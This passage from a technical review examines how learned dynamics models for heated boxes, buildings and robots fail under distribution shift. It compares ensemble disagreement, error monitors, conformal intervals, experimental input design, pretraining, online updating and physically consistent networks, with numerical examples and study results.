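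*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) compared disagreement among three networks with physical error. The networks predicted how a T-shaped block would move when a robot pushed it across a simulated tabletop. They predicted one step ahead from the last three real images. In 200 pairs of runs, both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but Khan and Šiljak changed the simulation partway through one of them. The table shows the factor by which this change multiplied disagreement and physical error.

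| Change | Error in the block's position | Gap between predicted and next real image features | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

No detector could have predicted the shove in advance. But two steps later, when the networks had images of the displaced block, their disagreement was 0.74 times its level without the shove. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its level without the change, more than any of the physical changes did.

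The slippery floor and the new friction changed the system itself. In a test closer to input-pattern shift, the researchers gave the networks unfamiliar action sequences and let them run freely for ten steps. The position error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar sequences, but disagreement among the networks was only 1.2 times as large.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure on the slippery floor to the fact that the networks did not use the block's past motion. Replacing the two past images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of that motion, changed the prediction error by less than 3%. The training data had only one level of friction, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. None of the networks had learned to infer friction from motion, so they had no basis for different predictions when the friction changed. Khan and Šiljak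 therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

The study covers a single task, and its networks were trained with only about 5% as many updates as the published model they copied. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so the short training is unlikely to explain that result.

### When predictions drift back to familiar states

Disagreement within an ensemble can also fall during a long prediction because the model's errors move its predictions back towards states that are common in the training data. Suppose a heated box starts 12 °C above rest with the heater off and keeps 90% of its deviation at each step. Most of the training data are near 6 °C above rest, and the model wrongly moves each prediction 30% of the way towards that value. If the disagreement within the ensemble is a tenth of the distance from 6 °C, it shrinks as the predictions approach that value.

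| Step | Real value (°C) | Prediction (°C) | Error (°C) | Disagreement (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 7.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 6.17 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.46 | 6.00 | 4.55 | 0.00 |

The disagreement at step 20 correctly indicates that the model has plenty of data near 6 °C, but the real box is no longer near that temperature. A distance or density check on the predicted states would fail in the same way.

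Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found this pattern in recurrent state-space models, which compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how that list changes. Dreamer, a widely used method for training controllers inside a learned model, uses this design. The researchers trained two versions on four simulated tasks, in which a controller swings up a pole or makes a robot run or hop. They trained each version five times per task, for a million simulator steps each time. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next compressed state, and the researchers measured uncertainty by how much those predictions differed.

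From each training run, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest. They made ten 50-step predictions from each state. In one type of prediction, the model received a new image at every step, and in the other it received no new images. An added decoder turned the compressed states into body positions, and the researchers got the true positions by running the same actions in the simulator.

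When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and its initially large errors from unfamiliar starts shrank. In free-running predictions, the position error grew from both kinds of start, but the uncertainty stayed low for familiar starts and soon fell from high to the same low level for unfamiliar ones. Berger and colleagues show these results as curves averaged over 500 predictions per step and give no numerical error values.

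The choice of starting states may partly explain the fall in uncertainty. States selected for extreme uncertainty are usually followed by less extreme ones, whatever the model does. This effect cannot explain the results from familiar starting states, where the error grew while the uncertainty stayed low.

The free-running predictions also overestimated the reward. The familiar states came largely from a trained controller that performed well, so predictions that drift towards those states also drift towards high rewards. A controller trained inside the model could then learn to prefer actions that only seem to work.

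For comparison, Berger and colleagues plotted predictions from an ensemble that directly predicts a running robot's joint positions and speeds. From an unfamiliar starting state, the predictions became unstable and the ensemble's uncertainty stayed high, so the failure was easy to detect. They describe these plots as observations, not definitive findings.

The drift may depend on the type of model. In the block-pushing task, Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept rising over 50 steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Its rank correlation with the position error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15.

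### A Bayesian LSTM in 100 buildings

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each uncertain weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it samples the weights several times and calculates a result for each sample. The spread of the results measures its uncertainty, much like the disagreement in an ensemble, and can also be calculated before the system acts.

Hannula, Häkkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian LSTM for indoor temperature modeling*, used this method for 100 centrally heated apartment buildings. They trained a separate model for each building on hourly data from the heating seasons before September 2021, then tested it on the same building from October 2021 to April 2022, with 100 forecasts of 48 hours each. Only one layer of the network had uncertain weights.

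| Model | RMSE averaged over the 48 hours (°C) |
|---|---|
| Grey-box model in commercial use | 0.436 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.225 |
| Bayesian LSTM | 0.247 |

Both LSTMs were much more accurate than the grey-box model. The Bayesian LSTM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one in this test, although Hannula and colleagues say it generalizes better.

Hannula and colleagues tested the accuracy of the predictions but hardly tested the uncertainty estimates. They plotted the uncertainty for two randomly selected forecasts, using ten draws of the weights, but did not report how often the measured temperature fell within the predicted band or whether the band was wider when the error was larger. They also did not deliberately test the model outside its training conditions. The new winter may have included some unfamiliar weather, but the buildings and the season were the same, and the researchers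 did not report results for unusual days separately.

The way they calculated the band also makes it hard to interpret. They treated the errors of successive hours as independent but added their standard deviations. For independent errors, they should have added the variances, which after 48 equal steps gives a band about a seventh as wide. Either way, the band widens with every hour of the forecast, so a wide band at hour 48 is not a sign of unfamiliar conditions.

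As in an ensemble, all the draws can share an error that the training log doesn't reveal.

### Monitoring recent prediction errors

A monitor compares each prediction with the measurement that follows and raises an alarm when recent errors are unusually large. It needs no assumption about why the model is wrong, so it can detect a worn fan or a slippery floor as well as unfamiliar temperatures. In the block-pushing experiment, the gap between the predicted and real images triggered an alarm in 85% of the runs with the strongest shove, at a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of normal runs. Disagreement triggered an alarm in 6% of the runs with the strongest shove.

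The monitor can't assess a plan before the controller carries it out. It can also miss errors in the model. With the heated box under proportional feedback, for example, it would show no error for any of the three fitted models until someone changed the controller.

One-step errors can be too small to notice. An hour after the heater switches off, the model that treats the thick walls of a box as permanently warm has a one-step error of 0.28 °C, about half the uncertainty of the greenhouse sensor, but the forecast it made at switch-off is wrong by 1.30 °C. A monitor that keeps older forecasts will therefore detect some errors more easily, but it has to wait longer for each result.

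Prediction errors can also rise without any fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they often grow towards the end of a task or when a robot touches something. A test that compares errors before and after a supposed fault in the same run may therefore report a detection even if the fault had no effect. Comparing the later errors with those from normal runs at the same stage avoids this.

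A distance check can help find the cause of an alarm. Large errors close to the training data suggest that the system has changed or that the model lacks an important input. Large errors far from the training data suggest range shift or input-pattern shift, provided the distance is computed over a long enough window of commands.

### Conformal intervals and a change of controller

Every detector needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a guarantee. Suppose an engineer takes 99 prediction errors from data not used in training and sorts them by size, and the 90th smallest is 0.4 °C. The interval for the next prediction is the predicted temperature plus or minus 0.4 °C. If the new error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and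 so within the interval, however good or bad the model is.

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Readings from a machine often violate this even without a shift, because successive errors resemble one another, and a new controller violates it more seriously.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all situations. Suppose the interval of 0.4 °C contains the true temperature 95% of the time during short heating pauses but only 45% of the time during long ones. If long pauses make up a tenth of the log, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If a new controller spends 60% of its time in long pauses, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%, even though the box and the model haven't changed.

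Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, correct for this by giving each calibration error a weight,

w(x) = frequency of x under the new controller / frequency of x in the calibration data

In the example, errors from long pauses get a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and errors from short pauses get 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted errors then determine the interval. When the old and new frequencies are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones can estimate their ratio. The classifier needs the inputs that the new controller will produce but not their outcomes, so the interval can be corrected before an action is taken.

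Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a published world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. They drew the calibration data mostly from small movements and the test data mostly from large ones, which the model predicted less accurately. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of the outcomes.

| Strength of the shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
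| None | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Under the strong shift, the correction put most of the weight on a few calibration examples, so the 500 examples had an effective sample size of only about 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125 but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

The test also favored the method. The researchers only resampled existing recordings and did not run a new controller on the arm. Their classifier used the same measure of movement size that they had used to create the shift. A real controller can change many inputs at once, as well as the states the robot reaches later. The guarantee covers single steps and requires the system itself to stay the same.

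*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a safety margin to the old threshold instead of reweighting the errors. Setting the margin requires knowing or estimating the most that changing the controller can increase the error.

Weighting also requires the calibration data to include every kind of situation that the new controller will produce. If the log has no long pauses, the weight formula divides by zero, and there are no errors from long pauses to reweight. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) similarly points out that calibrating a detector's threshold limits how often it rejects familiar cases but does not ensure that it detects unfamiliar ones.

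## Widening the training data

A detector can show that an hour without heating is missing from a training log, but the model still needs data on such pauses to predict their effects. Engineers can widen the data by designing experimental inputs, by training on many other systems first, or by updating the model while it is in use. Each method adds a particular kind of variety, so a model that works in new buildings may still fail under a new controller.

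### Binary, multisine and stepped inputs

A pseudo-random binary sequence switches an actuator between two levels at irregular but repeatable times. The engineer chooses a basic interval and a whole number n, and the sequence repeats after 2ⁿ − 1 intervals. For n = 3, one such sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. When looped, it contains every pattern of three commands except 0, 0, 0. The longest run lasts n intervals at one level and n − 1 at the other.

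The heated box with thick walls needs two sequences because its air cools within minutes but its walls take hours. The longest run in this design is a pause in heating.

| Sequence | Interval | n | Longest pause | Time until it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 min | 5 | 10 min | 62 min |
| Slow | 45 min | 4 | 3 h | 11 h 15 min |

Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, used the same combination for simulated houses, with intervals of 20 and 210 minutes.

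The heater could also follow a multisine, the kind of signal in the Silverbox training data, around a constant level u₀:

u(t) = u₀ + A₁ sin(2πf₁t + φ₁) + … + A_F sin(2πf_F t + φ_F)

For the box, the waves could have periods from five minutes to six hours. Testing one frequency at a time would take longer because the system has to settle after each change, as *Data-Driven Modeling of Photosynthesis Regulation Under Oscillating Light Condition* (2025) explains. The phases φ determine how often the waves peak together. Aircraft engineers choose phases that keep the aircraft's movements small, according to *Comparison of Multisine Peak Factor Minimization Algorithms for Aircraft System Identification* (2026).

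For a linear system, an input with n frequencies provides enough excitation to determine 2n parameters, a result that *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) restates. Several actuators can run at once if each has its own frequencies, as in one of the designs in *System Identification of an Octocopter in Hover using Full-Harmonic Orthogonal Multisine Inputs* (2026). In the greenhouse, only the heater could follow a multisine, because the fans are on or off. A multisine around half power would rarely turn the heater off for an hour, so a neural network trained on the resulting data might still mispredict what happens when the heater stays off that long.

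Stepped inputs extend the temperature range gradually. In an experiment on heating plastic sheets, *Towards Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control for Heating Phase of Thermoforming Process* (2024) switched the power between two levels and raised both by 100 W every 200 minutes, up to 500 W, then lowered them again. The data therefore included warming and cooling at many temperatures. An engineer could also leave the box's thermostat in control and raise its target in steps of 2 °C. This makes the temperature range easy to set, but the thermostat still determines the heating pattern.

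### Filling the space of states

Space-filling designs choose inputs based on the states they produce. For the thick-walled box, each state is a combination of air and wall temperature. Full power after a long pause gives warm air and cold walls, while a short pause after hours of heating gives cooler air and warm walls. A thermostat with a constant target seldom produces either combination.

Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, trained a program by trial and error to choose such inputs. They divided the possible positions and speeds of a simulated mass on a spring into a grid of 30 × 30 cells. At each step the program received

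reward = (1 if the cell is new, otherwise 0) + 1/√(number of visits to the cell)

They compared the learned input with three standard ones on two systems, using 20 seconds of data and the same limit on force. The second system was a Van der Pol oscillator, whose damping depends on its position. Lower unevenness means the recorded states are spread more evenly over the area they cover.

| Input | Spring: area covered | Spring: unevenness | Van der Pol: area covered | Van der Pol: unevenness |
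|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multisine with low peaks | 19% | 1.09 | 37% | 1.77 |
| Sine wave with changing frequency | 45% | 1.44 | 31% | 1.43 |
| Multisine with space-filling phases | 47% | 1.99 | 36% | 1.75 |
| Learned input | 72% | 0.52 | 30% | 1.28 |

The learned input covered the most area on the spring, though it left a large gap in the center of the spring's range. On the Van der Pol oscillator it covered the least area, but its data were spread more evenly. Witmeur and colleagues have not yet tested whether models trained on these data predict better.

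The method needs a model of the system before the experiment begins. Witmeur and colleagues used the exact equations, but an engineer would have to start with a rough model from a preliminary test. That model may be wrong in the regions that need data. The grid also grows from 900 cells for two variables to 24 million for five.

### The cost in comfort, wear and safety

During a three-hour pause, the thick-walled box cools from 10 °C to 2 °C above room temperature. That is harmless in an empty box but could damage a plant or make a home uncomfortable. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that such tests are often infeasible in occupied buildings because they cause discomfort and add cost.

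The fast binary sequence switches the heater about 16 times an hour, compared with six for alternating ten-minute periods. An electronically controlled heater may tolerate this, but frequent starts wear out relays and compressors.

A test can also push equipment beyond its limits. When Witmeur and colleagues designed space-filling multisines without a limit on force, the force peaked at 1,533 on the spring, almost four times the limit of 400 used in their comparison. In the box, a temperature limit should override the test signal. The log should record the command that the heater actually received, so that the model isn't trained on heating that never happened.

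### Four ways to heat the same 64 houses

Simulation avoids these problems. In *Very Exciting*, Raisch and colleagues simulated the same 64 houses over the same two winters with four kinds of heating control, so each kind produced the same amount of data. They used the first winter for training and the second to choose the best version of each network.

In standard operation, a controller kept the target constant or lowered it at night. The binary design used the two sequences described above. The ramp design moved gradually between off and full power, with pauses at both ends. The random walk changed the power in small random steps with occasional jumps. The researchers trained three types of network on each data set and tested them, without further training, on 32 other simulated houses. The table shows the mean absolute error of predictions one hour ahead, in °C, first under standard control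 and then under model predictive control (MPC). The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network without recurrent memory.

| Training data | MLP, standard | MLP, MPC | LSTM, standard | LSTM, MPC | Transformer, standard | Transformer, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard operation | 0.07 | 3.56 | 0.08 | 1.14 | 0.03 | 1.31 |
| Binary | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Ramp | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
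| Random walk | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Networks trained on standard operation were the most accurate under standard control, but their errors were 15 to 52 times as large under MPC. Networks trained on more varied inputs had similar errors under both. The added variety prevented the failure under a new controller but made predictions worse in familiar operation, where the transformer trained with ramp data had four times the error.

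With all three types of network, ramp data gave slightly better control than data from the other two designs. Raisch and colleagues suggest that ramps help because they include intermediate power levels, which binary switching leaves out.

In the MPC test, a controller with a poor model can overheat a house, which pushes temperatures outside the model's training range while the control pattern is also new. Each controller used its own model, so the errors of 3.56 and 0.26 °C were probably measured on different temperature records. All the houses came from one simulator, and the controllers received perfect weather forecasts.

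In *BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026), training on more houses did not make up for a lack of varied control. The study trained one transformer on a year of data from a simulated house under a thermostat and another on a year of ramp data from the same house. It then varied the house's starting temperature and heating power and checked whether each model correctly predicted warming or cooling over the next 15 minutes. The ramp-trained model was right in 96% of cases, the thermostat-trained model in 76%, and a third model, trained on many houses under ordinary control, in 54%. The test used one house on one winter night, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other conditions.

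### Pretraining on many buildings

Pretraining can still reduce the data needed from a new building. An engineer first trains a network on data from many buildings, then continues training it on a short log from the new one, a step called fine-tuning.

In *GenTL*, Raisch, Goebel and colleagues (2025) pretrained an LSTM on 450 simulated houses in Central Europe. The houses combined five levels of insulation, three levels of heat storage, two window sizes, three floor areas and the weather of five cities. They fine-tuned the network on 30 days of data from each of 144 other houses and used it to predict the temperature over the next four hours. The average RMSE was 42.1% lower than with networks pretrained on a single house.

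Pretraining on one house was also less reliable. In 64 of 500 random pairings, the fine-tuned network did worse than a forecast that repeated the last temperature. This never happened with the network pretrained on 450 houses.

The *GenTL* test covers new buildings but not new control patterns. The new houses were in different cities, but their properties lay between those of the training houses, and the same kind of controller followed targets from the same range. The researchers also used the test error to choose when to stop fine-tuning, so the reported errors are probably too low. The single-house networks had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the individual errors.

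Transfer learning helped less in real homes with plenty of data. In *Building thermal dynamics modeling with deep transfer learning*, Li, Pinto and colleagues (2024) transferred networks between homes in three US states and improved on ordinary training by 10%. Their test, too, covered new buildings but not new control patterns.

Frison and Gölzhäuser (2024), in *Adaptive neural network based control approach for building energy control*, tested both changes. They trained two networks on seven simulated houses whose heating followed a fixed rule based on outdoor temperature. One was an LSTM with attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant inputs, and the other was a Temporal Fusion Transformer. They validated and tested both networks on other houses. The table shows the mean absolute error.

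| Network | Other houses, familiar control | Other houses, new controller |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.14 °C | 0.55 °C |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.12 °C | 1.38 °C |

Most of the increase probably came from the new controller and the temperatures it produced, although the weather year also changed. The transformer was slightly better than the LSTM under familiar control but much worse under the new controller. In one house, the transformer's controller overheated the room by up to 15 °C and used more than twice as much electricity as the LSTM's. Although the LSTM had an error of 0.55 °C, its controller used 11% to 15% less electricity than the old rule in three houses.

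Frison and Gölzhäuser also changed the conditions during use. After a simulated renovation, the LSTM's controller overheated the house by up to 2.8 °C. Control returned to normal once the network's 48-hour input window contained only data from the renovated house. The network's weights never changed, so the recovery came entirely from the new readings. When the target temperature dropped from 20 to 17 °C for a week, the controller took up to about 12 hours to adjust. The researchers report only room temperatures for these two scenarios, not prediction errors.

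| Study | New buildings | New temperature range | New control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raisch and colleagues, *GenTL* | Yes | Not tested separately | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Not tested separately | No |
| Frison and Gölzhäuser | Yes | In the worst failures | Yes |
| Raisch and colleagues, *Very Exciting* | Yes | Probably, in the worst failures | Yes |
| Koch and colleagues | No, except for the model trained on many houses | Yes, for the thermostat-trained model | Yes |

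### Training on the hardest systems

Meta-learning goes further than pretraining by training a network to model unfamiliar systems without fine-tuning. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, trained a transformer on randomly generated systems, each with a nonlinear function between two linear filters. The transformer received 400 steps of a system's inputs and outputs and predicted its response to 100 steps of another input.

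Standard training minimizes the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over all the systems, while the robust version minimizes the average over only those with the highest losses. If five systems have losses of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, the standard average is 3, while the average of the worst two is 5.5. After an initial period of standard training, Rufolo and colleagues generated 80 systems at each training step, calculated the loss on each, and updated the network using only the worst 32.

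The table compares the RMSE after equal numbers of training steps. For the generated systems, the unit is the standard deviation of the output.

| Test | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, as in training | 0.088 | 0.070 | −20% |
| Multisine | 0.151 | 0.130 | −14% |
| Random binary | 0.232 | 0.223 | −4% |
| Silverbox, familiar amplitudes | 0.00685 V | 0.00631 V | −8% |
| Silverbox, full noise test | 0.01088 V | 0.01079 V | −1% |

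The multisine and binary tests use new input patterns on the same class of systems. The full Silverbox test adds amplitudes beyond the recorded data, and robust training made almost no difference there. Both errors are well above the 3.98 mV of the LSTM trained on the Silverbox itself.

The robust version had an advantage because it generated 2.5 times as many systems and trained for 29 hours instead of 17. When standard training used just as many systems, its error on multisines fell to 0.119, lower than the robust version's. But the longer training on white noise raised its error on binary inputs, the least similar signal, from 0.232 to 0.365. Robust training may therefore be most useful for limiting how much the network specializes in white noise.

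Choosing hard systems alone was not enough. When Rufolo and colleagues based the loss only on the size of the prediction errors, without the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, the robust version's error on binary inputs was 0.263, higher than with standard training.

Training on an even harder selection, the worst 32 of 160 systems, reduced the error in the extrapolation part of the Silverbox test from 0.028 to 0.024 V. However, it raised the error at amplitudes within the training range from 0.00631 to 0.00824 V.

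### Updating the model during use

A model can also learn from a shift after it begins, but its first predictions under the new conditions still depend on the old data. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch and colleagues measured the benefit of continued updates in 40 simulated houses over seven years, during which most houses had renovations, changes of occupants or both. They fine-tuned a pretrained LSTM for each house and then updated it every two months.

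| Method | Average RMSE, one-hour forecasts |
|---|---|
| No updates | 0.163 °C |
| Updates with new data and data from the same season a year earlier | 0.106 °C |
| Updates with all data since the last renovation or change of occupants | 0.109 °C |

The improvement came with a delay. In a separate test with monthly updates, errors rose after a change of occupants and settled again only after the next update included the new data. Mixing in old data can prolong the problem, because a model trained on both periods still partly fits how the house behaved before the change.

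Discarding old data can also reduce accuracy. In eight houses that did not change, a model updated only with the latest month had an RMSE of 0.084 °C in the fifth year. Adding data from the same season of the previous year reduced it to 0.072 °C. Raisch and colleagues do not consider forgetting a major concern for buildings, since only accuracy in current conditions matters. Forgetting could matter more for a greenhouse model updated all summer with the heater off, because predictions for the first cold night would depend on what the model had learned about heating.

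Simple models need less data for each update. In *Very Exciting*, Raisch and colleagues retrained a linear model every day on data from the previous 12 days. The first version, trained on standard operation, had an error of 0.10 °C under standard control and 0.66 °C under MPC. They do not report how much daily retraining reduced that error, but the resulting controller's total cost was only about 7% higher than the best pretrained network's. When they gave comfort 100 times as much weight, the heating in some houses oscillated under this controller and costs rose enormously.

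*ARCADE* (2025) updates a neural network in a similar way, adjusting only the last, linear layer and keeping the rest fixed. This makes updates fast, but the model can learn only those new responses that a weighted sum of its existing features can represent.

Data collected during use also come from a controller that relies on the model. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, points out that a network trained in advance changes the distribution of states once it starts to control the system, and recommends adapting the network on a slower time scale than the control. However, slower updates do not stop feedback from hiding the heater's effect.

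For example, suppose a correct model of the simple heated box, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), runs under the controller u(t) = −0.2x(t). The heater then wears out and delivers half as much heat, so the true rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t). Under the controller, the temperature follows 0.8x(t) instead of 0.7x(t). Gradient descent starts from the old coefficients and stops at the nearest pair of coefficients that fits the new data.

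| Model | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of u | Settling temperature at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.900 | 1.000 | 10 °C above rest |
| After the update | 0.996 | 0.981 | 255 °C above rest |
| True box with worn heater | 0.900 | 0.500 | 5 °C above rest |

The updated model predicts perfectly under the controller, but it attributes nearly all of the change to better insulation. If someone disconnects the controller and holds the heater at u = 1, its prediction is far worse than the old model's.

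Adding a small varying signal to the controller's command would separate the two effects. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses such a signal in its experiments to make data collected under feedback informative. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation* studies signals that fade over time, which would reduce the discomfort and wear. But if the heater wears out after the signal has faded, the log will again contain too little information to determine what changed.

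## Building physical knowledge into the model

The updated model of the worn heater fitted its data perfectly, yet it predicted that steady heating would warm the box to 255 °C above its resting temperature. An engineer who knows the box would reject that number without more data. Engineers can build such knowledge into a model from the start by adding a learned correction to a physical equation, fixing the direction of some responses inside a network, or using a network to set the parameters of a physical model. Each design rules out some wrong predictions but still allows others.

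### A learned correction to a physical equation

The greenhouse's hybrid model uses the corrective source term approach. It starts from the heat balance of the air and adds a learned term r:

dT/dt = H/(ρVC) − F(T − T_room)/V + r

T is the air temperature, H the heater's power, F the airflow through the fans and V the volume of the box. ρ is the density of air and C its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. The first term is warming by the heater and the second is cooling by the fans. The corrective source term r accounts for everything else, such as heat lost through the walls.

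At each step, Rasheed and colleagues first solve the equation without r to get a provisional temperature. A small neural network then computes r from this temperature, the room temperature, the heater power and the fan state. Finally, they solve the equation again with r included.

Training requires examples of the correct r. *Deep neural network enabled corrective source term approach to hybrid analysis* (2021) obtains them by inserting the true temperatures into the incomplete equation and calculating the difference between its two sides. For example, if the physical terms give a rise of 0.5 °C in a minute and the air actually warmed by 0.2 °C, the ideal correction is −0.3 °C per minute. For heat spreading in two dimensions, *Combining physics-based and data-driven techniques for reliable hybrid analysis and modeling* (2022) shows that the ideal correction makes the solver reproduce the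 true temperatures exactly. But calculating it requires the next true temperature, which is unknown during prediction, so the solver uses the network's estimate of the correction, which is learned from the training data.

Suppose the physical equation for the simple heated box assumes that no heat escapes, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The box actually keeps only 0.9x(t), so the right correction is −0.1x(t). If all the training data are near x = 5, a constant correction of −0.5 also fits them well. If an engineer instead estimates the heat loss at 8% per step and includes it in the equation, the correction left to learn is only −0.02x(t), or about −0.1 near x = 5.

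| Physical equation | Learned correction | Error at x = 20, without correction | Error at x = 20, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat loss | −0.5 | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Heat loss of 8% per step | −0.1 | 0.4 °C | 0.3 °C |

Both hybrids are accurate near x = 5. At x = 20 the correction does little for either hybrid, and the second is more accurate because its physical equation left less for the network to learn.

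The greenhouse equation probably leaves a great deal for the network to correct. At full power with the fans off, the equation's physical terms predict warming of about 33 °C a minute, while the hybrid in the companion paper's example predicted a rise of 2 °C in ten minutes, or 0.2 °C a minute. If the fans were off in that example, the network canceled about 32.8 of the 33 °C a minute. A 1% error in that correction would be about 0.33 °C a minute, more than the warming the hybrid predicted.

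The design does not guarantee the direction in which the prediction responds to a change in input either. The network receives the heater power as an input, so raising the power increases the first term but may lower r by more. Rasheed and colleagues likewise conclude that the physical equation helps somewhat with extrapolation but cannot make up for conditions missing from the training data.

### Fixing the direction of a response

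In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) designed a network in which heating can't lower the predicted room temperature. They split the predicted temperature T into two parts, D and E.

D(t+1) = D(t) + f(D(t), q(t))

E(t+1) = E(t) + a u(t) − b(T(t) − T_out(t)) − c(T(t) − T_next(t))

T(t+1) = D(t+1) + E(t+1)

The function f is a neural network built around an LSTM. Its inputs q are the sunshine, the time of day, the day of the week and the month. The second line resembles an ordinary grey-box model. In it, u is the heating power, T_out is the outdoor temperature and T_next is the temperature of the neighboring room. Cooling is negative power and has its own coefficient in place of a. Training fits the coefficients and the network together.

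The heating power never enters f, so the network cannot distort its effect. One extra unit of heat raises the temperature by a at the next step. The warmer room then loses more heat, and a fraction 1 − b − c of the extra warmth remains after each further step. After j steps, the effect is

a(1 − b − c)ʲ⁻¹

This is positive if a, b and c are positive and b + c is below 1. More heat then never lowers the predicted temperature, however unfamiliar the inputs. The same is true of a warmer neighboring room or warmer weather. With the plausible values a = 0.05 and b = c = 0.001, an extra unit of heat adds 0.05 °C after 15 minutes, and 0.041 °C of that remains a day later.

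### A bedroom in Switzerland

Di Natale and colleagues tested the network on more than three years of data from a bedroom in Dübendorf, near Zurich. It predicted the temperature over three days in 15-minute steps. For comparison, they removed E and gave all the inputs to the neural network, which left an ordinary LSTM model. The table shows losses averaged over three training runs and multiplied by 1,000.

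| Model | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.76 | 2.17 |
| Physically consistent network | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The ordinary LSTM fitted the training data much better than the physically consistent network, but in one example it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on, an error its low training loss did not reveal. The physically consistent network's equations rule out this error. Its validation loss was also 18% lower on average, but its worst run (1.93) was about equal to the best LSTM run (1.92), so the evidence that it is more accurate is modest.

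Di Natale and colleagues also compared their best network with a grey-box model that had a single capacitance. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Hours ahead | Grey-box model | Physically consistent network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 °C | 0.31 °C |
| 6 | 0.58 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 24 | 0.93 °C | 0.77 °C |
| 72 | 1.48 °C | 0.88 °C |

The network did worse at one hour because it warms up by predicting the previous three hours, so its forecast may start from a temperature that differs from the measured one. Its advantage after three days may come partly from being trained on three-day predictions, whereas such grey-box models are usually trained on single steps. This difference in training also mattered greatly for the valve and robot networks. The researchers also chose the best network by its validation error and reported its accuracy on the same data, which makes the errors look somewhat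 too small.

Those data came from the same bedroom under its usual control. To see how the network responded to new heating patterns, Di Natale and colleagues took a recorded period and applied only the first half of its heating, only the second half, or none. The predictions changed in the right direction each time, but without measured temperatures for these patterns, they could not check whether the size of the changes was right.

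### The right sign with the wrong size

A sign condition removes some of the ambiguity that feedback creates. Under the proportional controller u(t) = −0.2x(t), a family of models fitted the data logged from the heated box perfectly. The condition excludes models in which the heater cools the box or does nothing, but many others remain.

| Fraction of deviation kept per step | Effect of one unit of heat | Settling temperature at u = 1 | Sign condition |
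|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.25 °C | 25 °C above rest | Met |
| 0.9 (true box) | 1 °C | 10 °C above rest | Met |
| 0.8 | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C above rest | Met |
| 0.7 | 0 °C | At rest | Violated |
| 0.5 | −1 °C | 2 °C below rest | Violated |

Any settling temperature above the resting temperature is still possible. To identify the true model, the engineer has to measure the size of one coefficient, for example in a separate cooling test.

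Di Natale and colleagues used the starting values for training to give the model some knowledge of the size of physical effects. For instance, they assumed that full heating warms the bedroom by 1 °C in two hours. Training could then change these values, and the final ones varied with the network's random starting point. Unrealistic starting values could make the model much worse. The researchers did not force the coefficients to stay positive, but the coefficients remained positive in every experiment. In use, an engineer should enforce this condition or at least check it, because the guarantee depends on it.

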